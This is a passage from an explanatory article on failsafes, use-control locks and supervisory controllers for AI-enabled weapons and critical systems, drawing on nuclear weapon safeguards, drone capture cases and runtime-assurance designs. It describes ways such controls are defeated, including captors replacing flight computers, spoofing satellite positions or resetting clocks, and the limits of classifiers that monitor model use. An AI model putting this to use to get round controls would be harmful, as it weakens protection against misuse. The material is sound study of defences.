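# Failsafe mechanisms and supervisory algorithms for preventing unauthorised or accidental use of AI-enabled weapons and critical systems

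## What these safeguards are and what they guard against

Failsafe mechanisms and supervisory algorithms are safeguards for machines that can kill people or wreck property if they act at the wrong moment or for the wrong person. A failsafe is a design feature that puts a system into a less harmful state when something goes wrong. On a train, for example, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst hose brings the train to a halt. A supervisory algorithm, or supervisory controller, is a simpler program that watches a complex one and overrides it when it is about to break a stated limit. Engineers check the simpler program separately. Nuclear weapons, aircraft and chemical plants have had similar safeguards for decades. Armed forces and infrastructure operators now need them for systems that contain AI, such as drones that find their own targets or software that runs part of a power grid.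 The safeguards are meant to prevent both unauthorised and accidental use, and there are cases of each from recent wars.

### Unauthorised use and accidental use

The Vampire is a Ukrainian six-rotor bomber drone that carries up to 15 kilograms. Russian soldiers collect the ones that come down on their side of the front, repair them and fly them against Ukrainian forces. Российская газета's *Что вообще происходит* (2026), published in a Russian state newspaper, relays an army technician's claim that his side had rebuilt more than 170 of them since January 2025. The technician, call sign Voron, cited a radio intercept in which Ukrainian soldiers could not understand why their own Vampire was dropping anti-tank mines on them. The figure rests on his word, but the practice itself has better support. Levytska (2026), in *Russians are repairing captured Ukrainian Vampire drones*, reported that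 a Canadian open-source analyst had found a Russian registry of 3D-printed spare parts. Her source, Militarnyi's *Russians Become Dependent on Repairing Captured Ukrainian VAMPIRE Bomber Drones*, adds that the workshops work on the flight software and control channels. Xataka's *El arma nocturna más terrorífica de Ucrania tiene un problema* reports that many of the drones crash more or less intact after Russian jamming cuts their radio link, and that the workshops then install equipment that works with Russian networks.

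Unauthorised use is use by someone who lacks the right to order it, such as a thief, a captor or an officer acting without orders.

In the second case, early on 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles in the Red Sea at two American F/A-18 fighters that were coming in to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman. One missile hit the first jet just after its two crew had ejected, and the other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which draws on the Navy's investigation, the cruiser's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship missile like those that the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel movement, had been firing at the carrier group. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening,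 according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The friend-or-foe system, which sends out a radio query and waits for a coded reply, was also faulty, and the sailors on watch did not know it. The Navy's own summary, which Seawaves reprinted, stresses too little joint training and too little "forceful backup" from the people around the captain.

This is accidental use, a harmful action that no authorised person intended. The American military's official term for it in weapons is unintended engagement. Because weapons are meant to do harm, *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), counts as an accident any harm to people nobody meant to harm, or harm at a time or place nobody intended. The Gettysburg incident fits this definition, as does the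 shooting down of two friendly aircraft by Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq in 2003. The more recent loss of three American fighters in Kuwait also fits, though how it happened is less clear. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* suggests that a crewed Kuwaiti jet was responsible. If the magazine is right, no safeguard inside a missile battery would have prevented the losses.

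Accidental and unauthorised use need different safeguards because they go wrong at different points. The captain of the Gettysburg was authorised to order a shot, so a lock that checks who gives the order would not have stopped him. His crew needed a check on what the missile was about to hit. A captured Vampire bomber drone that drops a mine on a trench is doing what its makers built it to do, so checking the action would not reveal that the wrong person is at the controls. The remedy there is use control, meaning technical measures that let a weapon or system work only after valid authorisation. A captor with a workshop can still remove a lock in the radio or the flight computer by replacing that part.

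The categories overlap somewhat. A rule that forbids any weapon release over Ukrainian-held ground is a check on the action, but it would also hinder someone who captured the weapon until they rewrote the software.

People chose the target in both cases. Russian crews steer the rebuilt Vampires, and the Gettysburg's captain decided to fire. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It is subject to both problems, and nobody is present at the moment of attack to notice them, although the many people in the room on the Gettysburg did not notice in time either.

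### The parts of a safeguard

Most safeguards consist of a measurement, a rule, an action and the equipment and power that support them. The friend-or-foe system, for example, measures whether an aircraft sends back a coded reply. The rule is roughly "do not fire on anything that gives a valid reply", and the crew follows it by withholding fire. The system depends on the transponder in the jet, the receiver on the ship, electrical power at both ends and the software that displays the result.

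The problem on the Gettysburg was in the supporting equipment, and the rule was useless without it. A jet whose reply gets lost looks much like a missile that never sends one. This kind of fault makes the crew more likely to fire, whereas the train's air brake stops the train when its hose bursts. Navy officials told TWZ and other reporters that the friend-or-foe software problem affected ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the combat system the ships share.

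A safeguard can fail to respond to a dangerous event (a missed detection) or intervene when nothing is wrong (a false alarm). *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) illustrates both with invented but plausible stories. In one, a storm damages a chemical plant's sensors, the control software keeps indicating that conditions are safe, and chlorine escapes through vents that should have been shut. In the other, driverless taxis that brake for human faces also brake for a singer's face on the side of every passing bus, causing thousands of collisions.

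Designers usually cannot reduce missed dangers and false alarms with the same adjustment. If a safeguard intervenes whenever a danger score passes a threshold, lowering the threshold catches more real dangers but also produces more false alarms. The problem is worse when real dangers are rare. Suppose one action in 100,000 is dangerous and the safeguard wrongly intervenes in one harmless action out of 1,000. Over 100,000 actions, it will raise about 100 false alarms for one real danger, even if it never misses a real danger. Operators who see so many false alarms for each real one tend to distrust the alarm or switch it off.

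Safeguards also differ in when they act. Some prevent the harmful action from starting, as a code lock does. Others limit the damage an action can do, for instance by confining a drone to a marked area or giving it only one munition. A third group stops an action already under way, such as a command that makes a missile destroy itself in flight. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. By that definition, prevention reduces how often harm occurs, while limitation reduces its severity. Stopping an action also reduces severity, if there is time. The Gettysburg launched its two missiles within about a minute of each other, so an order to cease fire would have had to follow the first launch almost immediately to prevent the second.

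### Always and never

Nuclear weapons engineers work to two demands, known together as always/never. A weapon must always work when someone with the authority orders its use, and it must never work otherwise, even after a theft, fire, plane crash or circuit fault. Either demand is easy to meet alone, but most devices that help meet one make the other harder to meet.

Adding locks to a weapon reduces the chance of wrongful release but makes the weapon more likely to fail on a valid order. Suppose a weapon has *n* locks, all of which must open before it can fire. Each lock opens when it should not with probability *p* and stays shut when it should open with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance of a wrongful release is then *p*ⁿ, and the chance that at least one lock blocks a valid order is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which is close to *nq* when *q* is small. If *p* and *q* are both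 1 in 100 (numbers chosen only for the arithmetic), a single lock has a 1 in 100 chance of each error. Three locks reduce the chance of wrongful release to one in a million but raise the chance of blocking a valid order to about 3 in 100. Adding firing circuits, any one of which can fire the weapon, has the reverse effect, making failure on a valid order less likely and wrongful release more likely.

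This result depends largely on the locks failing independently. If all three contain the same defective chip or draw on the same power supply, the one-in-a-million figure no longer applies. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault or condition disables several safeguards at once. The fleet-wide fault in the friend-or-foe software is an example, because a second cruiser with the same software would have been a poor check on the first.

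The best-known "never" device is the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that blocks arming or launch until someone enters the right code. The drawback is that a crew cut off from whoever holds the code cannot fire. Conventional air defence faces the same trade-off with less time to decide. Air Force Times reported that Houthi forces had tried to hit American naval forces more than 200 times since October 2023. A stricter rule for identifying targets before firing would protect pilots but leave sailors more exposed to such attacks.

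### When "off" is not the safe state

The burst brake hose works as a failsafe because a stationary train is usually safe. Many systems have no equivalent safe state. A nuclear reactor can shut down, but its core still needs cooling for a long time afterwards. An aircraft in flight cannot simply stop. An air-defence battery that shuts down harms nobody directly, but it leaves the people beneath it unprotected, and they may die if missiles are on the way. Stopping can also cause harm directly, as in Arnold and Toner's example of taxis whose safety feature causes collisions by braking on a city street.

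The designer has to decide which state is less harmful for each system, and often for each phase of its operation. The fallback is the action or backup program that takes over when a supervisory controller intervenes. For an aircraft, it might be level flight or a climb away from the ground. For an air-defence battery, the right fallback is contestable, because holding fire and continuing to fire at confirmed missiles put different people at risk.

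Some designers have deliberately built fail-deadly systems, the opposite of failsafe, in which damage or loss of contact with commanders leads towards an attack. The Soviet Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, entered service in January 1985 to guarantee retaliation even if a first strike had killed the leadership. Valery Yarynich, who helped to develop it, described its logic as a chain of conditions. A high official has to switch it on in a crisis. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors then monitor for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If they register one, the system tests whether its links to the General Staff still work. If the links work and there are no further signs of attack for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shuts down. If the links don't work, authority to launch passes to the duty officers in a deep bunker, who can send up command rockets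 that broadcast the launch order to the remaining missiles.

Former Soviet officials disagreed in the early 1990s about how automatic Perimeter was. One general described a system in which sensors alone would trigger a launch; another said that the military had considered automatic triggers and rejected them as too dangerous. Most later accounts say that a launch also required the officers in the bunker. If these accounts are right, Perimeter makes retaliation more certain ("always") by treating lost communications as evidence that the capital has been destroyed, and relies on a few people underground to prevent an accidental or unauthorised launch ("never"). Yarynich also thought Perimeter could make leaders less hasty, because one who received a doubtful warning could switch it on and wait instead of launching at once for fear of losing the chance. That argument is coherent, but it depends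 on the sensors and the officers being right in a situation that nobody can fully rehearse.

### What machine learning changes

Engineers of conventional safety-critical software start from a specification, a written statement of what the program must do, and test the program against it. They also list the ways each part can fail and design safeguards against each. A machine-learned model has no such specification. A training algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the model makes few errors on a set of examples. The rule the model uses to identify an "enemy vehicle", for example, is implicit in those numbers, so the designer cannot list in advance all the ways it can fail.

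According to the National Academies' committee, a trained model's outputs are always approximate and cannot be trusted for inputs outside the coverage of its training data. Coverage is hard to define for images, because every picture is far from every other when compared by raw pixels. The model is bad at detecting that an input is new to it, and engineers cannot find the gaps in coverage by inspecting its internals. An adversary can also cause large mistakes with small changes to an image. The committee notes that a 5 per cent error rate counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, while the most critical subsystems need failure rates below one in a billion. These figures are only loosely comparable, because one is measured per image and the other over time, but the gap is very wide, and the committee considers it "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical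 learning alone".

Engineers could define the operating envelope of an older system fairly exactly, as the range of conditions for which they had designed and tested it. The limits of a learned model's envelope are unclear, and the model can cross them without stopping. UNIDIR notes that a failed weapon may go on functioning "in a very altered way". Arnold and Toner sort AI failures into three categories by cause. In a robustness failure, unusual inputs make the system malfunction. In a specification failure, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer wanted. An external safeguard might catch either of these. In an assurance failure, the safeguard itself has failed, because people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs.

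### Control and oversight

People often use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably, in law and in conversation. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes them. Control is the power to intervene, through technical and operational measures that prevent a failure and are in place before or during operation. Oversight is monitoring and review, usually afterwards or at the policy level, to detect failures, repair them or discourage future ones. Audits of logs and reports of near misses are oversight. An alarm that alerts a human to an anomaly is also oversight, and it prevents harm only if that human has some means of control.

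The Red Sea incident shows that human monitoring does not guarantee intervention. At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, the strike group's legal officer saw that a supposed missile was marked as a friendly aircraft, and a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, according to an Air Force Times report on the investigation.

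Manheim and Homewood argue that control requires either limits defined in advance or a person who judges in real time what to allow. Defining limits is routine for a fuel-injection pump, whose engineers know every relevant condition, but much harder for a learned model in surroundings its designers did not foresee. Real-time judgement fails when the machine is faster than the person, and an operator whose only job is to approve what the machine proposes adds what Manheim and Homewood call "a veneer of human oversight". Designers can still limit a weapon's position, running time and number of shots without knowing how its model recognises a target, because ordinary instruments measure all three.

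## Locks that require authorisation

Locks that require authorisation take effect before a weapon moves or fires. They have been used longest on nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) and *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) both include measures that only delay unauthorised use in their definitions of use control. The 2024 document adds that to "prevent" something means to make it less likely, with no absolute assurance. A lock that only delays use is still valuable because it gives guards time to recover a lost weapon. The rules in the department's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of an official handbook, require guards to do whatever it takes to recover the weapon immediately.

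The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2024) also requires protection against "denial of authorized use", the "always" half of always/never.

### The permissive action link

In the 1950s the United States placed nuclear weapons with allied forces across Western Europe because it was politically impossible to keep an army there large enough to stop a Soviet armoured invasion. Under American law only the president could order their use, but control on the airfields could be very weak. By one later account, inspectors at a German base found an aircraft on alert with working nuclear weapons, a German pilot in the cockpit and one 18-year-old American sentry with a carbine. The sentry told them he would shoot the pilot if he tried to take off without permission, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist from Los Alamos, told him to shoot the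 bomb instead.

President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for the weapons in Europe in June 1962. The military had strongly opposed them. According to *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004), officers resented the suggestion that the country could not trust them, and they feared that a lock would make the weapons less reliable. They accepted the locks because they could then move weapons closer to the front without giving the Soviets usable weapons if a position fell. The locks therefore reduced the risk of unauthorised use but also encouraged commanders to place weapons where they were more likely to be captured.

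In the basic design, shown in a declassified proposal from 1961, a small decoder sits in a part of the weapon that is hard to reach, and a cable connects it to a socket near an access door. The decoder keeps critical arming circuits disconnected until it receives the right code through the cable. Later versions built on this principle.

| Category | Code length | What it introduced |
|---|---|---|
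| A | 4 digits | An electromechanical switch for missile warheads; the crew entered the code on a portable device that plugged into the weapon |
| B | 4 digits | Code entry from an aircraft cockpit; later models limited the number of tries |
| C | 6 digits | A longer code, with limited tries |
| D | 6 digits | Several codes per weapon, so that one message could unlock a whole group; other codes for training or for disabling the weapon |
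| F | 12 digits | Partly electronic operation, and permanent disablement after too many wrong codes |

These descriptions come from declassified papers and outside researchers, who disagree on some points, such as whether Category D could already disable a weapon permanently.

The limit on tries matters at least as much as the length of the code. In a hypothetical case, a thief who could test one four-digit code every ten seconds would get through all 10,000 in about 28 hours. If the weapon allowed only ten tries, the chance of guessing the code would fall to 1 in 1,000. It would be 1 in 100,000 with six digits and 1 in 100 billion with twelve. The drawback is that the legitimate crew would also have only ten tries before the weapon had to go back to the factory.

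A thief with a workshop would probably try to bypass the lock rather than guess its code. Bypassing the early links was difficult but possible. From 1961, scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory worked on making a weapon that would become useless if anyone tampered with its lock, rather than on making the lock indestructible. The Department of Defense describes two such features, neither of which is on every weapon. An active protection system senses an attempt to reach critical components and destroys them automatically. A command disablement system lets a person destroy essential components non-violently, which would be useful to a unit about to lose its position.

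Bellovin draws two design rules from the published material. The vital secret must not be inside the device, where an attacker could find it by taking the device apart. The lock must also interrupt a path that every weapon of its class needs in order to work. He found no sign that anyone could bypass the newest version, but he admits that he knows nothing definite about how these links work.

An organisation can still make its own lock ineffective. According to Bellovin, the launch code for US strategic missiles was set to eight zeros in the 1970s. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, attributed this to a fear that the real codes would not be available in a crisis. The Air Force later told a congressional committee that no such code had ever been used to enable a Minuteman missile. If Blair was right, the lock was soundly engineered but did not stop anyone who knew the code.

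### Fires, falls and insiders

A permissive action link prevents people from using a warhead without the correct code. American warheads have a separate set of safeguards against accidents, such as an aircraft fire that sends current through damaged wiring. Designers enclose the components that can cause a detonation in a barrier that keeps out electrical energy. Current can pass through the barrier only at gates called strong links. Each strong link opens on one particular pattern of long and short pulses, and locks up if it receives anything else.

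The pattern is not secret, because it only has to be one that no accident, such as a lightning strike, will produce. Bellovin gives its length as 24 bits. If a fault generated 24 random bits, the chance of a match would be 1 in 2²⁴, or about 1 in 17 million. Real faults are not purely random (a loose contact may chatter at a steady rate), so designers avoid patterns with symmetry or repetition.

Under current requirements, each warhead has two strong links with different patterns. One opens only on a signal that a human enters and that the weapon cannot store. The other depends on an environmental sensing device, which detects whether the weapon is moving as it would in a real delivery. For a missile warhead, this means strong acceleration, then free fall, then deceleration as it re-enters the atmosphere. The device prevents a detonation on the ground after a crash and hinders a thief who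 has the warhead but no missile, but it does much less against someone who has seized both.

A fire that burns long enough will destroy any barrier. Designers therefore add a weak link, a component that the weapon needs to detonate but that fails at a fairly low temperature or stress. The usual example is a capacitor that melts early. They place the weak link next to the strong link so that both get equally hot, and the weapon can no longer detonate by the time the strong link gives way.

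The Department of Defense requires the chance of a premature nuclear detonation to be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million for each credible accident. According to published analyses, a single strong link isolates the warhead to better than 1 part in 1,000. Two of them reach one in a million if they fail independently, which is why their patterns differ. In 1961, before this design existed, a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina, and the crash operated all but one of the safety mechanisms in one of its two bombs.

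The American military relies on the two-person rule to guard against insiders with legitimate access. At least two people with clearance must be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman launch centre, the two key switches are too far apart for one person to turn both, and the crew of a second launch centre must concur. These checks establish that an order is genuine but not that it is sensible, and the president does not need a second person's agreement to give the order.

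The Department of Defense revised the standards behind these measures in December 2024, the first substantive change since 1960, according to its *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*. The fourth standard now covers unauthorised actions "by physical or digital means", and a drone's lock has to be largely digital from the start.

### Signed software and expiring orders

A cryptographic signature is the digital counterpart of a coded switch. The weapon's owner uses a private key, a long secret number, to compute a signature for each approved program. The weapon holds a matching public key, which can verify a signature but cannot create one. When the weapon starts up, a small program in permanent memory checks the signature on the main software and loads the software only if the signature is valid. A captor who reads out every byte finds only the public key, so the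 design follows Bellovin's rule of keeping the secret outside the device. A retired chief cryptographer of the National Security Agency claimed that Kennedy's 1962 order led the agency to invent public-key cryptography, though Bellovin could not confirm it.

Commanders can sign orders in the same way. A signed order might name one drone, one area, a start time and an end time. The drone's software would release a weapon only while all these conditions were met. The signing key can stay at a headquarters far from the front, where a raid is unlikely to reach it. Without the key, forward units can use the orders they receive but cannot extend them.

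Signatures alone are not enough, because a captor might replace the public key or remove the instruction that checks the signature. The public key therefore has to be stored in memory that nobody can rewrite, inside a chip that erases its contents when someone opens it. Designers can also encrypt the targeting model and include the decryption key in the order. A captor who skips the signature check then still has no usable model. During a mission, though, the drone has to hold the decrypted model in its memory.

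The logic of the nuclear safeguards carries over to AI-enabled weapons, because none of these checks depends on how a learned model reaches its outputs, but the conditions are far less favourable. A warhead spends most of its life behind fences and armed guards, and if it is stolen, its lock has to hold only until they recover it. An attack drone flies towards the enemy, often crashes there, and has to be cheap enough to lose. Its sensors are also easier to fool, because a drone usually gets its position from satellite signals that an opponent can jam or imitate, while a missile's accelerometer measures a launch, which is very hard to fake.

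### A drone that falls into enemy hands

Suppose a headquarters signs an order that enables one bomber drone in one district from 06:00 to 12:00. At 09:00, jamming cuts the drone's radio link, and it comes down nearly intact on the enemy's side of the line.

Suppose someone captures an armed drone three hours before its authorisation to drop bombs in one district expires. If the drone accepts steering commands from any radio on the right frequency, the captors can fly it and drop its bombs inside the district until then. To prevent this, the owner has to authenticate the command link separately from the strike authorisation. The area limit should stop the captors from using the drone elsewhere, unless they feed it false satellite signals that make it calculate a position inside the district.

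If a drone's order expires at noon, captors need a new order to use the drone after that, and they cannot forge one. They might still set the clock back and reuse the old order. A counter that can only go up solves part of this, since the drone can refuse any order number it has already used. The drone also needs a clock that keeps running when someone removes the main battery. If the drone loses track of the time, the safe response is to refuse orders, but then a friendly crew also loses the use of its drone when the clock battery dies.

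Workshops like those that rebuild captured Vampires are harder to stop, because they can replace the flight computer that holds the lock and reuse the motors, frame and bomb racks. For a drone like this, the lock costs the captor a new computer and some labour. It protects more if most of the drone's value lies in an encrypted targeting model, because the captor then gets an airframe without the part that finds targets.

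The lock also does not prevent an accident at 08:00, when the drone is with its owners and inside its district, but its model mistakes an ambulance for an armoured vehicle. The signature is valid and the time and place are right, so the lock lets the drone drop the bomb.

Shorter orders would give captors less time to use a drone. If a drone is equally likely to be captured at any point during an order, its captors have an average of three hours left on a six-hour order and thirty minutes on a one-hour order. But with one-hour orders, a six-hour mission requires five renewals by radio. If each renewal has a 90 per cent chance of getting through the jamming, only 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, of the drones stay enabled to the end. The other 41 per cent shut down even though nobody has captured them. An army losing drones at that rate would probably go back to longer orders.

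### Kill switches in exported arms

Interest in locking conventional weapons grew after June 2014, when the Iraqi army abandoned Mosul. *Should weapons have a kill switch?* (Johnson and Alluri, 2015) reports that, by some accounts, the Islamic State captured three divisions' worth of American-supplied Humvees, tanks, helicopters and anti-aircraft missiles. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, asked whether the supplier could have switched them off like a stolen phone. In *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry* (2014), he suggested that manufacturers could build such a mechanism from basic signature and authentication technology. A summary on Slashdot, *Could Tech Have Stopped ISIS From Using Our Own Heavy Weapons*, describes the suggestion as a tank that needs a renewal code, signed by the owning country, every six months or so.

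A kill command works only if the signal reaches the weapon, so a captor can defeat it by blocking the antenna. A renewal code prevents this because the weapon stops working unless a new code arrives, but an enemy who blocks renewals for long enough also disables the rightful owner's tanks. With six months between codes and the option of typing one in by hand, that would be hard to do, but a captor could also have a working tank for up to six months. When Popular Science asked Zittrain in *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?* how the signals would travel on battlefields with no phone masts, he pointed to the secure links that already control drones from thousands of miles away.

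Commenters on Schneier's *Kill Switches for Weapons* (2014), a post on the security expert's blog, were mostly scornful. One noted that satellite-navigation jammers cost a couple of hundred dollars. Another argued that a kill switch would give hackers a new way in, which was a greater danger than captured equipment. Soldiers, this commenter said, should destroy what they cannot take with them. That advice is reasonable for an orderly retreat, but the Iraqi army had not followed it at Mosul.

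Zittrain himself warned in Scientific American that kill switches could increase arms transfers, because exporters would feel assured that they could control the weapons later. If the switches then proved easy to circumvent, the world would be worse off. Locks on nuclear weapons in Europe had similarly persuaded generals to move bombs forward, though those locks appear to have been hard to defeat.

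The buyer worries instead that the lock will work and the seller will use it. This worry became public in March 2025, after the United States had suspended military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine, when European politicians and commentators asked whether it could also ground the F-35 fighters it had sold to their countries. The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme replied that the aircraft had no kill switch, and Belgium's chief of defence said it was not remote-controlled. Nobody produced public evidence of a hidden switch. However, most operators depend on the United States for spare parts, software updates and the data files that help the aircraft identify threats. A cut-off would make the fleet less capable over the following weeks and months, but it would not bring down a jet in flight. This dependence works somewhat like Zittrain's renewal code, although nobody designed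 it as a lock and no contract need describe it as one.

### Locks in AI chips

US legislators have made the same argument about the processors that train and run large AI models. American export rules restrict sales of the most powerful ones to China, but smugglers have evaded the rules by going through third countries. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported high-end chips to include a way to verify their location. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who worked on a companion effort in the House, also wanted chips that would not start up without a valid export licence.

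The location check can use the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a key stored in its hardware and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Because the signal must travel both ways, a reply that arrives after *t* milliseconds puts the chip within 150*t* kilometres of the server, or 600 kilometres for a reply after 4 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem nearer without extracting the key. The practical weakness is that ordinary networks also delay replies, so even chips that have not been smuggled often seem further away than they are.

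A location check only informs the exporter; disabling the chip is a separate function. Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, objected to both kill switches and back doors in August 2025. Its security chief, David Reber, argued that any built-in means of disabling a chip is a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile states would try to exploit, and that it would damage trust in American technology. The objection is strong because a stolen master key could disable a whole product line at once, a common-cause failure. It is weaker against a check that only reports a location, and by December 2025 Nvidia had built optional software that could estimate where its chips were.

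China objected as a customer. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and cited the American proposals for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors. Chinese officials, like the F-35's buyers, became wary of the product without proof of a switch. The White House's AI action plan had recommended exploring location checks that same month, but Congress did not pass the Chip Security Act in 2025.

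### Keeping the model in the data centre

A developer can avoid the problem of captured software by giving customers cloud-only access. The model stays on computers in a data centre, and customers send requests and receive answers over a network. This offers more protection than any lock in a drone, because the data centre's operator can close an account in seconds and a captured terminal contains no model to copy.

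OpenAI announced its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon hours after the defence secretary moved to blacklist its rival Anthropic over the terms of military use. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, OpenAI promised that its technology would not direct autonomous weapons, and offered cloud-only deployment as a way to enforce the promise. The reasoning is that a weapon making split-second decisions must carry its model on board, because an enemy can cut its link to a distant data centre. On this reasoning, OpenAI's models cannot make those decisions if the company never supplies them for on-board use.

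Anthropic rejected the premise that cloud-only access keeps a model out of weapons. Battlefield networks can link drones to data centres, and armed forces want to keep that link open because it gives them access to better models. A drone of the kind already flying in Ukraine may carry a small vision model on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, to judge whether something is a target, and rely on the cloud for the rest. A large model in the cloud could then help to choose where the drone looks and what it attacks without being on board. Cloud-only access prevents OpenAI's model from being the last component before the explosion, but the model could still contribute to every earlier step.

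OpenAI also planned to run classifiers, smaller programs that screen how customers use its models. According to Transformer, a source familiar with the negotiations told The Verge that classifiers could not confirm whether a human had reviewed a strike, and that OpenAI could not use them to block an action the government considered legal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that the company does not get to make operational decisions. If that account is accurate, OpenAI could technically withdraw access at any time but has agreed not to in some of the cases that worry its critics. Withdrawing access in the middle of an operation could also harm soldiers who rely on the model.

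### Copies without locks

The nuclear analogy is weakest when the thing to protect is a file. A warhead is scarce, takes a state to build, and has its lock built in, so the lock is still there if someone steals it. A model's weights, the numbers that training has produced, are data, so a thief can make thousands of copies and leave the original in place. The thief can then run the copies on other computers, with software that doesn't require the owner's signature check. Encryption protects the file only until someone obtains the key or reads the weights from the memory of a running machine. If a developer has published the weights openly, it can't revoke access to the copies people have already downloaded.

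The usual reply is that model weights do nothing without a processor, and the most capable processors are scarce. Only a handful of companies can make them, they cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and nobody can copy one over a network. A lock built into the chip would therefore still restrict a stolen model if that model needs such chips, as the largest models do, at least for now.

If a Raspberry Pi can run the small vision model that guides a drone onto a vehicle, a lock in a data-centre chip would have no effect, because boards like that are on sale everywhere. For small drones, it may be better to put the lock in the munition, where a fuze could require a signed code before it arms. This would stop an enemy from using captured bombs. It would probably not have helped the Ukrainian soldiers whose own Vampire drone was dropping anti-tank mines on them, because the Russian crew flying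 it likely had its own mines.

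## Supervisory controllers that override an unsafe action

Even after a valid order has opened the lock, the software that flies a drone or runs a reactor can still produce a bad command. A supervisory controller has to catch that command before the motors or valves carry it out. The best-known design is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Simplex was first meant to let engineers try out new, complicated control software on safety-critical machines and update it while the machines were running.

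A Simplex system has a main controller, a fallback, a monitor and a switching rule. *S3A* (2012) describes the approach as "using simplicity to control complexity". The main controller performs well but is too complex for anyone to verify. The fallback performs less well, and may only stop the machine, but it is simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly. The monitor checks the machine's state, and the switching rule determines when control passes to the fallback and when it returns.

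Runtime assurance is the broader name for safeguards that check a controller's commands during operation and alter the unsafe ones. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) stress that such a safeguard does not depend on how the main controller works, whether that controller is a human pilot, a conventional program or a neural network. Checking the safeguard gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat the check when they change that controller. This is especially useful for machine learning models, which developers retrain often and cannot verify in the usual way. The National Academies' committee noted that standards in some safety fields explicitly forbid certain uses of machine learning.

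### One control cycle

Control software repeats a short cycle many times a second. In a drone with a Simplex design, the cycle might run as follows:

1. Sensors measure the drone's position, speed and attitude, and send the readings to the main controller, the fallback and the monitor.
2. The main controller computes a command, such as "full speed ahead". The fallback computes its own command at the same time, such as "brake and hover".
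3. The monitor calculates where the drone would be at the next check if the motors carried out the main controller's command.
4. If the fallback could still keep the drone within its limits from there, the main controller's command goes to the motors. Otherwise the fallback's command goes instead.
5. The motors carry out the command, and the cycle starts again.

*A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) also has both controllers compute an output every cycle, so the fallback's command is ready if the monitor needs it.

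The designer also has to choose when the main controller regains control. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the main controller takes over again once the system is safe and stable. If control returns as soon as the drone is back inside its limits, the main controller may steer towards them again, and the two controllers can alternate rapidly. A latched design avoids this by keeping the fallback controller active until the drone meets a separate release condition, such as ten seconds of steady hovering.

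If all the parts ran on one computer, a crash or a hacker could disable them all at once. The design in *S3A* therefore puts the fallback and the monitor on a separate chip, and the monitor also checks the computer system itself for signs of an attack. Separate chips do not help if a sensor they share gives a false reading, which is a common-cause failure.

### Which states are safe

A machine can comply with every rule now and still be certain to break one later. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall, which has not yet hit the wall but cannot brake in time to avoid it.

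They therefore distinguish between two sets of states, where a state is a list of the quantities that matter, such as position and speed. The constraint set contains every state in which the machine currently obeys the rule. The safe set is smaller and contains only the states from which the fallback can keep the machine obeying the rule from then on. A machine that starts in the safe set under the fallback's control never leaves it, a property called forward invariance. The safe set depends on the fallback as well as the rule, so a car with better brakes has a larger safe set.

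Engineers often describe the safe set with a function *h*(*x*), where *x* is the state. The function is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside, so *h*(*x*) ≥ 0 must hold at all times. To show that the fallback meets this requirement, engineers check that it can keep *h* from decreasing wherever *h* is zero.

For a vehicle driving straight at a boundary, the function is easy to find. A vehicle at speed *v* with braking *a* needs *v*/*a* seconds to stop, and its average speed meanwhile is *v*/2, so it travels *v*²/2*a*. If the boundary is at distance *d*, then

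*h* = *d* − *v*²/2*a*.

This is the distance the vehicle would have left after stopping.

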